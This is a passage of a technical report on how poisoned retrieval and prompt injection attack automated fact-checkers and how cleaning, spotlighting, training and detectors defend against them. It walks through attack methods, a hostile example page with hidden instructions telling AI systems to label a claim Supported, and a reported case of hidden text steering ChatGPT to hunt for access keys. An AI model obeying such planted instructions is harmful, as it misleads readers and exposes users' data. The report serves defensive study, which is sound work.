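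The version of Fact2Fiction that spread its passages evenly supports this explanation. On InFact, its passages made up almost the same share of the evidence (24.8%) but reversed only 33.6% of verdicts, slightly fewer than PoisonedRAG. How the hostile passages were distributed across sub-questions mattered far more than their number. An operator testing such a system should calculate the malicious share for each sub-question, because the overall figure for InFact would look reassuring.

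### The price of publishing reasons

Fact2Fiction uses the justification to decide which sub-questions get the most passages and to tailor the false answers. The next table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate fell without each use.

| Hostile passages per claim | DEFAME: no targeting | DEFAME: no tailoring | InFact: no targeting | InFact: no tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 (1%) | 7.8 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
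| About 16 (2%) | 8.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| About 33 (4%) | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| About 66 (8%) | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 6.6 |

He and colleagues treat 12.4 points, the largest loss in any single test, as the most that transparency helps an attacker. But they never removed both uses of the justifications at once, and if the two losses on InFact at 1% simply add up, the total is 15 points. However, the 12.4 figure is probably too high in one respect, because the attacker without targeting spread the passages evenly. A real attacker who had never seen a justification could still guess that an inspection matters more than public opinion.

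An attacker without the justification can also make up for it by adding more passages. With 16 evenly spread passages, the attack reversed 52.6% of InFact's verdicts and 43.8% of DEFAME's, more than it did with eight targeted ones. Targeting therefore saved the attacker roughly eight passages per claim in these tests. Eight more passages are trivial to add to a stored collection but might take substantial effort to place on the open web.

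The loss to readers is harder to measure. Braun and colleagues argue that people must be able to scrutinise and challenge automated verdicts, partly because the public often accuses even human fact-checkers of bias. They also had people rate reports on 36 claims, and the raters found that DEFAME's reports justified their verdicts better than reports GPT-4o wrote without searching, although the two were about equally coherent. So readers can apparently tell a well-supported verdict from a merely fluent one when they can see the evidence. Braun and colleagues did not test what happens when the reasons are missing.

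A rough calculation suggests that withholding reasons does more harm than good for most claims. If attackers target one claim in 100, hiding every justification would prevent at most 12.4% of 1%, or about one wrong verdict per 800 claims. But these systems also make many mistakes without an attacker. Putta and colleagues list an accuracy of 72.4% for InFact on the AVeriTeC development claims, so 27.6% of its verdicts are wrong. If published reasons helped someone catch even one in 220 of those ordinary errors, that would make up for the wrong verdicts that hiding them could prevent. The balance could shift for a claim whose verdict somebody badly wants to change, such as one about a candidate just before an election.

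Shortening the justification would probably protect little, because an attacker can learn which sub-question to target from a single sentence saying that an inspection found the Harwick deck sound. Readers also need that sentence most, and removing it would leave them with a label and no explanation.

The attack works only if the fact-checker judges the claim again after the attacker has read its reasons and planted the passages. A verdict that an organisation has already published from saved evidence does not change when a new page appears. The risk is greater for services that run a new search for every request, such as the bots on X that answer users' questions. An operator of such a service could store each verdict and reuse it for a while, which would delay the second search the attacker needs without hiding anything from readers. Wrong verdicts would also last longer, so the operator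 would need a way to correct them early.

Withholding justifications is also less effective when a fact-checker's code is public. DEFAME's code is public, so an attacker can run a copy, submit the claim and read the copy's justification. Secrecy therefore mainly protects fact-checkers whose design is private, and only from attackers who need the justifications. ADMIT, the attack by Wu and colleagues, does not use its target's justifications.

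### Agents that search repeatedly

Some fact-checkers decide after each search whether to search again. Wu and colleagues tested ADMIT on agents of this type, built with ReAct, a method in which a model repeatedly writes out its reasoning, searches, and reads the results. They used the same four datasets and numbers of hostile passages as their main experiment, but added the passages for all the claims to the collection at the same time.

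| Claims | Reversed with one hostile passage per claim | Reversed with five |
|---|---|---|
| General (FEVER) | 51% | 92% |
| Climate (Climate-FEVER) | 57% | 91% |
| Science (SciFact) | 65% | 94% |
| Health (HealthVer) | 37% | 88% |

Repeated searching did not protect these agents and may have made them more vulnerable. The averages are about 53% and 91%, compared with 38% and 68% when GPT-4o judged the claim from ten passages. The comparison is loose because the agents may have used a different model or read a different number of passages. The agents retrieved at least 99% of the hostile passages, so rephrasing their searches did little, if anything, to help them avoid those passages.

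Wu and colleagues observed that the agents tended to settle on a definite answer even when the evidence conflicted. In one of their examples, the agent checks whether the television series *Stranger Things* is set in Bloomington, Indiana. It searches once, reads that the setting is a fictional town called Hawkins, and correctly returns Refuted. A false passage in the first set of results could end the search just as quickly.

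DEFAME has the same weakness, since it searches again only after a verdict of Not Enough Evidence. A convincing false passage in the first round produces a definite verdict, which prevents the later searches that might have exposed it. Braun and colleagues found that premature judgement was among DEFAME's common errors even without an attacker. An operator could require at least one further search for evidence against the provisional verdict, though this would take more time and computing. Neither team tested such a rule against hostile pages.

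The agents' results may not hold for complicated claims. Many claims in FEVER state a single simple fact, so there is little to split and perhaps no sub-question that could reveal the origin of a false story. AVeriTeC's claims come from the work of human fact-checkers and can often be split into more questions. However, an attacker can choose a simple claim, and the Harwick claim is not much more complicated than the one about *Stranger Things*.

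Hostile passages can also reach claims the attacker did not target. This almost never happened in the main agent test, with no cases in three of the datasets and 0.8% in the health set. But in a separate test on health claims, Wu and colleagues aimed the passages at broad topics instead of exact searches, and passages meant for other claims reached 26% of claims. A fact-checker that handles many claims on one subject could therefore retrieve the same false evidence repeatedly.

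### From stored collections to the live web

All these attacks took place in stored collections, so none of them had to get a page into a search engine's results. This matters particularly for DEFAME, because Braun and colleagues rely on a variety of sources and the search engine's own quality checks to guard against unreliable sources. On AVeriTeC, DEFAME searches the stored items by meaning instead of using Google, so the attack never had to get past a search engine's quality checks.

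Fact2Fiction's hostile items were also unusually short, with at most 30 words each. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), which describes another competition entry, reports a median length of 28 sentences for the stored documents. If a retriever represents a whole article with one embedding, a short item about a single question can match a search more closely than an article that answers that question in one paragraph among many. A page on the live web usually contains more than 30 words, so a false statement would be mixed with other text unless the fact-checker split the page into passages.

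DEFAME's live version takes the top three pages for each search, while the version with a stored collection takes five items. To place eight items in live search results, an attacker might therefore need several pages that rank near the top for different searches. One long page could supply several of the items, but it would have to rank well for each sub-question.

A stored collection also stays the same between the attacker's first look at the justification and the attack. On the live web, a search engine might take days to index the false pages, and in the meantime the council could publish its full inspection report. The fact-checker's next justification might use that report, which the attacker had not prepared for.

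In other ways the live web may be easier to attack. AVeriTeC's collections include the evidence needed to reach the correct verdict, but for a new claim that evidence may not be online. If nobody has published the inspection summary, the retriever can't find an accurate answer to the sub-question about inspections, and a single false page could determine the fact-checker's answer.

To keep its evaluations fair, DEFAME's live search skips major fact-checking sites and, when the claim's date is known, accepts only pages published before the claim. In everyday use, this date limit would also exclude pages that an attacker planted after reading the justification, provided the pages' dates were genuine. But it would exclude legitimate later evidence too. If someone made the Harwick claim on the evening of the closure and the council posted its notice the next morning, the fact-checker would never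 retrieve the notice.

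## Cleaning, escaping and marking retrieved text

A fact-checker's program handles all retrieved text before the model reads it, so the operator can delete parts of the text, alter it or label it as outside material. The operator can also choose a model trained to ignore instructions in such text. These defenses work mainly against planted instructions and don't stop false statements written in ordinary prose.

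### Why escaping works for databases

Suppose an organisation keeps its published fact-checks in a database and lets visitors search by author. Its program builds each command in SQL, the usual database language, by pasting the visitor's text between two quotation marks:

SELECT claim FROM checks WHERE author = 'Smith'

The quotation marks in the database command show where the name begins and ends. A search for O'Brien breaks the command because the apostrophe ends the name after the O, and the database parses the rest as part of the command. This causes only an error, but SQL injection exploits the same weakness.

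Escaping fixes this by doubling the apostrophe, which SQL then treats as an ordinary character inside the name. A parameterised query is safer still, because nobody has to remember to escape anything. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database's parser works out the command's structure without the name, so whatever the visitor typed can only fill the placeholder.

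Both remedies depend on a formal grammar, a set of exact rules that determine each character's role. In SQL, only a few characters can end a piece of data, so a program can find them all without knowing what the data means. English has no such characters, and a sentence that tells AI systems to label the Harwick claim Supported means the same thing inside quotation marks as outside them. The model has to understand quoted text, such as the council's closure notice, to judge the claim, and the same ability lets it understand the instruction.

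*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection with a weakness in early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices. Some callers learned to imitate the tones and make free calls, until telephone companies moved the signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues would like a separate channel for language models too, but see no straightforward way to build one with current designs. They consider language models to be in a worse position than the old networks, because the control tones used frequencies outside the range of speech, while operators and attackers both write their instructions in ordinary words.

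### Removing what readers cannot see

Suppose an attacker publishes a page about the Harwick footbridge with four hostile parts. The first is an HTML comment (a note in the page's code that browsers do not display) with an instruction to label the closure claim Supported. The same instruction appears in white text on a white background and in a visible paragraph addressed to AI systems. The fourth part is another visible paragraph, which states that an engineer found cracks in the deck.

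The easiest defence is to parse the HTML and discard comments, scripts, server headers and metadata. This removes the first instruction and many of those already on the web, most of which are in places browsers do not display. It is also reliable, because HTML has a formal grammar, so a parser can tell exactly where a comment begins and ends.

The white text remains after this step because it is an ordinary paragraph in the page's code, and a separate style rule sets its colour. Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) describes a similar trick in a shared document. The researcher Bargury hid a 300-word instruction in white, size-one type, which a person would probably miss but a model would still read. When the user asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, the hidden text directed it to search the user's files for access keys instead.

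To remove such text, a program can load the page in a browser, apply its styles and keep only what a visitor could see. One test is the contrast between text and background, for which web designers use the formula

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05),

where L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker, each from 0 to 1. White on white gives 1 and black on white gives 21. The program could drop text with a contrast close to 1, text in minute type and text positioned outside the page.

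Loading every page in a browser is much slower than parsing it, and it runs the page's scripts, so the operator has to isolate the browser from other systems. A strict rule against hidden text also deletes legitimate text, such as image descriptions for blind readers and answers that open when a visitor clicks on a question. If the council explained the closure under a heading that opens on a click, the rule could delete the best evidence against the claim. A program can open such headings before it reads the page, but each exception takes work and gives attackers a possible way around the rule.

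Discarding metadata often removes the publication date and the author's name. Without dates, a fact-checker cannot tell whether the inspection summary is newer than a report of cracks, or check a claim on a page that it is the latest report. The operator can keep this information by extracting individual fields in a fixed format. A field that accepts only a year, a month and a day cannot hold an instruction, so it is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query in the process, though the date may still be false. An author's name is free text and could contain an instruction, so the program should at least limit its length.

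### Normalising characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters and several versions of many ordinary letters. Invisible characters can carry text that visitors to the page can't see, or split a word so that a search for it fails. Normalising text means deleting invisible characters and replacing unusual versions of a letter with the standard one.

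Normalising changes nothing on the Harwick page, because the white text consists of ordinary letters and is hidden only by its colour. It mainly helps later steps that search for exact strings. It has to run before those steps because it can produce a string they search for, for example by turning an unusual bracket into a plain one.

Persian and Hindi use invisible joining characters in normal spelling, and Arabic or Hebrew text that contains numbers may need invisible marks to set its direction. Thorough normalisation can also damage evidence. For example, the widely used form NFKC converts raised digits to plain ones, so 10³ becomes 103. An operator who checks claims about measurements should use a milder form and delete only the invisible characters that the page's language does not need.

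### Escaping delimiters and marking boundaries

Delimiters are the headings or special marks that separate the operator's instructions from the evidence, and an attacker can copy them into a page. Escaping works against exact copies, as it does in SQL, because the delimiter is a known string and a program can remove every copy of it.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence, modelled on parameterised queries, that filters delimiters out of retrieved text. The filter repeats until the text stops changing, because removing one delimiter can create another. If the delimiter were the word END, for example, removing it once from ENENDD would leave END. StruQ also reserves special tokens for its delimiters, and no web page can produce them once its text has been filtered.

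StruQ reduced the rate at which copied delimiters made two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, follow a planted instruction from 96% of tests to 0%. This result reflects both the filter and special training of the model, and another result suggests that the training matters a great deal. Delimiters unlike the real ones worked in 29% of tests on the undefended Llama and 71% on the undefended Mistral. StruQ reduced both rates to 0%, even though a filter for exact copies would miss many of these delimiters.

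Operators who use a commercial model usually send a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool, and a software library adds the delimiters. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) says that a well-written library prevents text in one message from escaping into another. Retrieved pages belong in the role intended for outside material, often the tool role. If an operator pastes them into the user's message instead, the model receives the attacker's text as if the user had written it.

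A simpler measure is to put a mark before and after each passage and tell the model never to obey anything between the marks. Hines and colleagues tested this on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing a variation of an order to reply with a single keyword. About 60% of these attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model. A warning in the operator's instructions made little difference by itself, but adding the marks cut the success rate by about half.

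Hines and colleagues nevertheless advise against relying on fixed marks, because an attacker who learns them can copy them. They suggest choosing a new marker at random for every call to the model. If the marker has k characters from a set of N, the chance of guessing it is

1 / Nᵏ,

which for five characters from a set of 30 is one in 24.3 million. This prevents the attacker from faking the end of a passage. It does nothing to the visible instruction on the Harwick page, which can stay inside its boundary and still influence the model. Boundaries also have a second use in a fact-checker, since the program can write each passage's web address and date beside its marker, outside the attacker's text.

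### Keeping the origin of text visible

Boundary marks may be hundreds of words away from the sentence they are meant to label. Hines and colleagues therefore tried changing the whole text so that every part shows where it came from, a family of methods they call spotlighting. In one version, datamarking, the program replaces each space in the document with a special character and tells the model it has done so. In another, the program converts the document into a code such as base64, which represents any text with 64 plain characters, and the model decodes it while reading.

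Datamarking reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo from about 50% to 3.1% when the task was to summarise the document. In question answering, which is closer to a fact-checker's work, 8.0% of attacks still succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo with datamarking, and 1.0% against GPT-4. Encoding lowered the rates on GPT-3.5 Turbo further, to 0.0% for summaries and 1.8% for question answering.

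These rates probably make spotlighting look more effective than it would be in a fact-checker. Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model returned the keyword alone, so a summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. An attack on a fact-checker only has to change the verdict, and the model could describe nine Harwick passages accurately and still return the wrong label. The planted instructions were also crude and similar to one another.

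It is not clear why spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues designed it to make the text's origin obvious, but admit that they do not fully understand its effect. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's Gemini models, describes a version that inserts a marker into emails every eight characters. It helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction, which made the model less likely to act on it, and it would probably work poorly against attacks in some languages. If this explanation is right, spotlighting makes commands harder to recognise without teaching the model to distrust their source. The markers mostly preserved the quality of summaries, so a false statement about cracks would presumably remain just as readable.

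Datamarking did not measurably harm GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on four standard language tests. Encoding harmed that model's performance badly but left GPT-4's largely unaffected, and decoding occasionally introduced mistakes or invented text. Base64 encoding also makes a document at least a third longer, so a fact-checker that cuts off evidence at a maximum length would lose more of it.

Both methods can make quotations inexact, because a model that reads altered text may copy the markers into its justification or misquote the original when it tries to restore the wording. The safest solution is to number the passages and store the originals. The model then gives the number of the passage it relies on, and the program copies the quotation from the stored text.

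### Paraphrasing

A fact-checker can also reword text, which may defeat attacks that depend on the original wording. In a test by He et al., the attacker prepared hostile passages for the original claim, at the 1% poisoning rate, and the fact-checker then judged a paraphrase of that claim. The table gives the percentage of attacked claims affected.

| Attack and fact-checker | Reversed, original claim | Reversed, paraphrase | Any wrong verdict, original claim | Any wrong verdict, paraphrase |
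|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact2Fiction on DEFAME | 42.4 | 39.4 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Fact2Fiction on InFact | 46.0 | 39.4 | 65.3 | 59.9 |
| PoisonedRAG on DEFAME | 33.5 | 34.2 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| PoisonedRAG on InFact | 35.8 | 35.4 | 53.6 | 54.7 |

For Fact2Fiction on DEFAME, the improvement from 42.4% to 39.4% is about eight claims out of 269, and the share of wrong verdicts did not fall. Hostile passages still made up 62.6% of the retrieved evidence, down from 64.8%. This is expected when a retriever ranks by meaning, since a paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning. The larger drop on InFact is more encouraging, but it appeared with only one of the two attacks.

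Another defence, which He and colleagues did not test, is to reword the retrieved passages. This may turn a planted command into a harmless description, such as a note that the page contains a request for AI systems to give a particular verdict. However, the model doing the rewording has to read the command and may follow it. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite commands without carrying them out, it produced a correct paraphrase only 19.8% of the time. Rewording therefore requires a model that can already resist planted instructions.

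Paraphrasing also changes the exact wording, which can alter the meaning. "The inspector found no cracks in the deck" does not mean the same as "the inspector found the bridge sound". A false statement may also become more convincing when a model rewrites clumsy prose in a neutral style.

### Ranking instructions by their source

The remaining methods change the model itself. One is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024. Developers train a model to rank instructions by the role of the message that contains them, so that an instruction in a retrieved page cannot override the operator's. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's current order, from highest to lowest priority, as system, developer, user and tool.

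They also state the rule formally. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the set of responses that the higher-ranking roles allow, and Cᵢ the set that the next role's instructions allow. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. If a fact-checker's operator only asks for one of the four labels, a page's instruction to return Supported is compatible with that request, and on a literal reading the model should comply. The operator can make the two instructions conflict by stating that the verdict must follow from the evidence and that no passage may dictate it. A well-trained model might ignore the page's instruction anyway, but the extra sentence is easy to add.

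Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks in which a low-ranking message conflicts with a high-ranking one. A second model wrote new conflicting messages throughout training, and a program scored the responses. Across 16 tests, the model resolved an average of 94.1% of conflicts correctly, up from 84.1% before the training. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Scores on science and mathematics questions hardly changed, but the share of chats in which judges preferred the model to an older one, o1, fell from 71% to 66%. Many of the tests involved users trying to override an operator, so they are weaker evidence about instructions in web pages.

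The kinds of conflict in the training data also matter. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's goals from the constraints on how to carry it out. They found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no examples of conflicting goals. Adding such examples improved two open models on tasks absent from the training. A page that tells a fact-checker to write a poem instead of a verdict would presumably create a conflict between goals.

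*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and accounts for the severity of each violation during training. The hierarchy ranks the right to give instructions, which is separate from how far to believe a page. No evidence page should have that right, so it would be a mistake for an operator to use the extra levels to rank the council's website above a forum.

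### Training models to ignore instructions in data

StruQ uses only two categories, instructions and data. Its training set was built from a standard collection of tasks with good answers. StruQ left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, it added an extra instruction to each example that came with data to process, but kept the original answer as the target. The model therefore learned to answer as though the extra instruction were absent.

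*SecAlign* (2024) describes a successor that also trains the model on responses to avoid. Each training example pairs a desirable response, which answers the operator's request, with an undesirable one, which obeys the planted instruction. Training makes the desirable response more likely relative to the undesirable one.

When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues applied SecAlign to a larger model, its success on harmless agent tasks fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign always placed the planted instruction at the end of the input, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even the user's own request. Their version, Meta-SecAlign, places the planted instructions at the beginning or the end at random and uses the original model's own answers as training targets. With both changes, success on the same tasks was 84.5%, although the rise above the original 59.8% seems specific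 to this model.

The table shows how often planted instructions succeeded before and after training. The tests differ, so two methods can be compared only if they were given the same test.

| Method and model | Attack tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-7B | Hand-written instructions | Up to 96% | At most 1% |
| StruQ, Llama-7B | Instructions written by another model for each task | 97% | 9% |
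| StruQ, Mistral-7B | Instructions written by another model for each task | 100% | 36% |
| StruQ, Llama-7B | Text optimised with access to the model's internals | 97% | 58% |
| SecAlign, Llama 3.3 70B | Extra requests in text to be processed (SEP benchmark) | 99.7% | 12.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign, Llama 3.3 70B | Extra requests in text to be processed (SEP benchmark) | 99.7% | 4.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign, Llama 3.3 70B | 2 to 10 instructions with one aim, within a news article | 52.9% | 0.0% |

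The news articles most resemble a fact-checker's evidence, and the result on them is excellent. But Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues did not test instructions that support one another across separate messages, which an attacker with several pages in the evidence set could use.

Their comparison with commercial models gives a further reason not to assume that resistance in agent tests carries over to verdicts. In the AgentDojo agent test, planted instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. On the SEP benchmark, the same models followed the extra request in 52.6% and 74.6% of cases, even though it arrived in the tool role. Both models resisted almost every attack on a different test of ordinary instructions, so the weakness is not general. They are also fairly old now.

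When researchers have adapted their attacks to a particular defence, they have generally succeeded far more often than the defence's original results suggested. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, respond by training on much stronger attacks and by correcting a fault in the training objective. SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign measure progress against the untrained model:

margin = log [p(good) / p(bad)] − log [p₀(good) / p₀(bad)],

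where p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, p₀ is the untrained model's probability, "good" is the response that ignores the planted instruction and "bad" the one that obeys it. The fault is that p₀ comes from the untrained model's reaction to the attack, which is the behaviour that training is supposed to remove. SecPO takes p₀ from the same input without the planted instruction.

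Suppose, for illustration, that the untrained model prefers the bad response by 9 to 1 when the instruction is present, and the good response by 99 to 1 when it is absent. Training that improves the starting odds 100-fold gives odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of the good response under the old objective, and 9,900 to 1 under SecPO's. The measured gain was smaller but substantial. With up to 800 attempts per agent task, attackers succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against an open model trained with SecPO, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The SecPO model showed no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary usefulness.

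Four of these training methods come from overlapping teams led by Sizhe Chen. The teams have openly acknowledged faults in their earlier work, but independent tests would make the results more convincing. An operator can apply such training only to a model whose weights are available. Anyone who buys access to a commercial model depends on the developer's training.

### The Harwick page after each step

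The table shows what happens to the four-part page at each step, in order. "Removed" means the text no longer reaches the model that judges the claim.

| After this step | Instruction in comment | Instruction in white text | Instruction in visible paragraph | False statement about cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping comments and metadata | Removed | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Keeping only displayed text | Removed | Removed, if the visibility test catches it | Survives | Survives |
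| Normalising characters | Removed | Removed | Survives | Survives |
| Escaping delimiters | Removed | Removed | Survives without any copied delimiters | Survives |
| Marking boundaries | Removed | Removed | Survives, with somewhat less effect | Survives |
| Spotlighting | Removed | Removed | Survives, with less effect | Survives |
| Paraphrasing the passage | Removed | Removed | May become a description, or may control the paraphrase | Survives in other words |
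| Using a specially trained model | Removed | Removed | Survives, but the model usually ignores it | Survives |

Removing the instructions is still worthwhile. In the rough model used earlier, the clean evidence makes Refuted 19 times as likely as Supported. Suppose the visible instruction divides those odds by 7 and the false statement divides them by 9. Together they reduce the odds of Refuted to 0.3, so Supported has a probability of 77%. If the fact-checker ignores the instruction completely, the odds are about 2.1 and Refuted keeps a probability of about two-thirds, so the verdict is right but much less secure than before the attacker published the page.

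Large operators combine several of these steps. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes fixed rules, separately trained defences and changes to the Gemini model itself. Fixed rules can't cover every wording, but Google can change them much faster than it can retrain a model, which makes them useful against newly discovered attacks. Gavish gives no success rates, so the account doesn't show how well these defences work.

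### Claims about planted instructions

Cleaning can remove the evidence needed to check a claim about prompt injection. If the claim is "The Harwick council website contains hidden instructions to AI systems", the evidence would be in an HTML comment or in white text, and a fact-checker that deletes both would find no support for the claim even if it were true.

An operator can store an unaltered copy of each page and use a program to search it for hidden text when a claim requires it. The program can report where the text was, such as in a comment or in white type, and pass it to the model between markers. An editor should probably check the result, since the model has to read an instruction closely to describe it. News reports that quote planted instructions pose the same difficulty in visible text.

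Training a model to ignore instructions seems to help here. On the test of rewriting commands without obeying them, Meta-SecAlign training raised the share of correct paraphrases from 19.8% to 78.9%. The trained model still fails about one time in five, so it is not ready to judge such claims alone.

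## Filters that screen retrieved pages

A filter checks each retrieved page or passage and removes or flags anything it classifies as hostile. After cleaning, the invented Harwick page still contains a visible instruction to AI systems and a false statement that an engineer found cracks. An instruction detector searches for instructions to a model, so it should flag the first and let the false statement through. A statistical filter tries to recognise fabricated evidence from measurable features, such as how predictable the wording is or how much a passage resembles the others retrieved for the same claim.

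Any filter can also flag genuine text, and a false alarm deprives the fact-checker of evidence. If a filter deleted the inspection summary from the Harwick evidence set, no remaining passage would directly contradict a report of cracks.

### Instruction detectors

The simplest detector is a list of suspicious phrases. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* used such a list for its counts. Trained detectors would have cost too much to run on the study's 1.2 billion pages. Phrase lists typically raise false alarms on security articles that quote attacks.

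A fact-checker reads perhaps 50 pages for a claim, so it can afford to run a trained detector on each one. The detector is usually a small language model trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. It scores each page, and the filter flags pages that score above a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets more attacks through. An operator can also ask a large general model whether a page contains an injection. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of screening 1,000 pages at about $0.18 for its own small detector and between $19 and $181 for leading general models. At 50 pages per claim, the small detector would cost about one cent and the general models about one to nine dollars.

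A detector can also use the signs of search manipulation that often accompany a hostile page. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, describe a filter that takes three measurements of each search result: its relevance to the query (r), its signs of search abuse, such as repeated query words or copied passages (a), and the resemblance of its wording to known instructions (i). The filter combines them into a risk score,

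score = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir),

where training sets b and the β weights, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The last two terms allow a suspicious feature to count differently on a page that ranks high. If the score exceeds about 0.974, the filter drops the page and the next search result takes its place.

Zhou and colleagues tested the filter on 300 queries they had not used in development, taken from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and abstracts. Each hostile page contained an instruction and one of four features: a title stuffed with query words, an opening summary written for the query, a near copy of a relevant abstract, or query words hidden in the metadata. With keyword search, the hostile page reached the top ten results in 94.1% of cases without the filter and 15.8% with it. The relative reductions were similar for two other search methods.

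The filter's threshold was chosen so that it would wrongly remove at most 0.5% of clean results in a separate set of queries. In the test, it removed between 0.59% and 0.65%. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.6% would remove at least one clean result from the top ten in about 6% of searches. Ranking quality on clean searches hardly changed.

Combining the measurements seems worthwhile. A filter that used only the wording of instructions left hostile pages in the top ten in 41.7% of cases. One that used only the signs of search abuse removed hostile pages about as well as the combined filter but did far more damage to the ranking of genuine results. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the filters at equal false-alarm rates, so the size of the combined filter's advantage is uncertain.

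The reduction from 94.1% to 15.8% is also likely to be smaller against new attacks. The kinds of instruction in the test were new to the filter, but all four page constructions had appeared during development. Some instructions got through much more often than others. Under one search method, half of the hostile pages whose instructions resembled ordinary questions about sentiment stayed in the top ten.

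The experiment also does not show that fewer attacks would succeed with the filter. In a follow-up with 104 cases, the filter kept the instruction out of the model's input in 83. But the two small models in that test did not clearly obey any instruction even without the filter, so there were no clear successes for it to prevent. The instructions also called for unrelated tasks rather than a particular verdict.

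### How well detectors transfer

A detector's score on one test is a poor guide to its performance on another. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA contains emails, tables and programming questions, while AgentDojo and τ-bench contain the records and messages that an AI agent receives from its tools. To get agent data that was certain to be harmless, Liu ran each task's correct sequence of tool calls without any model or attack. The table gives results for five detectors. For the last three columns, Liu set each detector's threshold separately for each benchmark so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless text.

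| Detector | False alarms on ordinary text, default threshold | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

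PIGuard's training data helps explain its result. The data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, so the detector had already learned what those inputs look like. The data also included most of the attack sentences that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside τ-bench records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the sentences it had seen in training and 55.8% of the others, so having seen them gave it no advantage, and the form of the surrounding text apparently mattered more.

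None of these benchmarks consists of web pages about a disputed claim, so an operator cannot use the table to choose a detector. But the table shows why the operator should test candidates on the pages the fact-checker retrieves. The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of page. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of AgentDojo's records. A fact-checker that retrieves statistical tables or database entries could therefore lose more genuine evidence than one that reads only articles.

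*BrowseSafe++* is closer to a fact-checker's input. It contains 38,675 pairs of web pages, and most of the planted instructions come from real websites. The two pages in a pair differ only in whether the instruction is present, so a detector cannot succeed by learning which topics are common on hostile pages. The next table shows results for 9,175 test pairs. Markdown is a lightly formatted text version of a page, similar to what many fact-checkers give their models. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

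| Detector | False alarms, HTML | False alarms, Markdown | Attacks caught, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (small trained detector) | 1.4% | 7.4% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | 15.1% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.3% | 21.0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | 3.8% | About 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 68.7% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 6.5% | 16% |

These false-alarm rates are high for a program that reads many pages per claim. If the errors were independent, a fact-checker that read ten clean Markdown pages per claim would wrongly flag at least one for 54% of claims with BrowseSafe-Guard and 81% with GPT-6 Astra. Web pages contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, which a detector has to tell apart from attacks. The clean pages in this test may contain more legitimate instructions than average, because each is a copy of a page on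 which someone had planted an instruction. The general models were tested with one fixed detection prompt, and a different prompt might change their balance of false alarms and missed attacks.

BrowseSafe-Guard has the best overall results, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained it on other pairs from the same collection, so Liu's findings suggest it might do worse on pages from elsewhere. Its performance also depended on the type of attack. In Markdown, the detectors missed many more attempts to override the model's preferences than they did in other forms of the page, while explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions were still relatively easy to detect. In Harwick's case, a line asking AI systems to prefer the blog over the council's pages could therefore be harder to catch than an explicit order.

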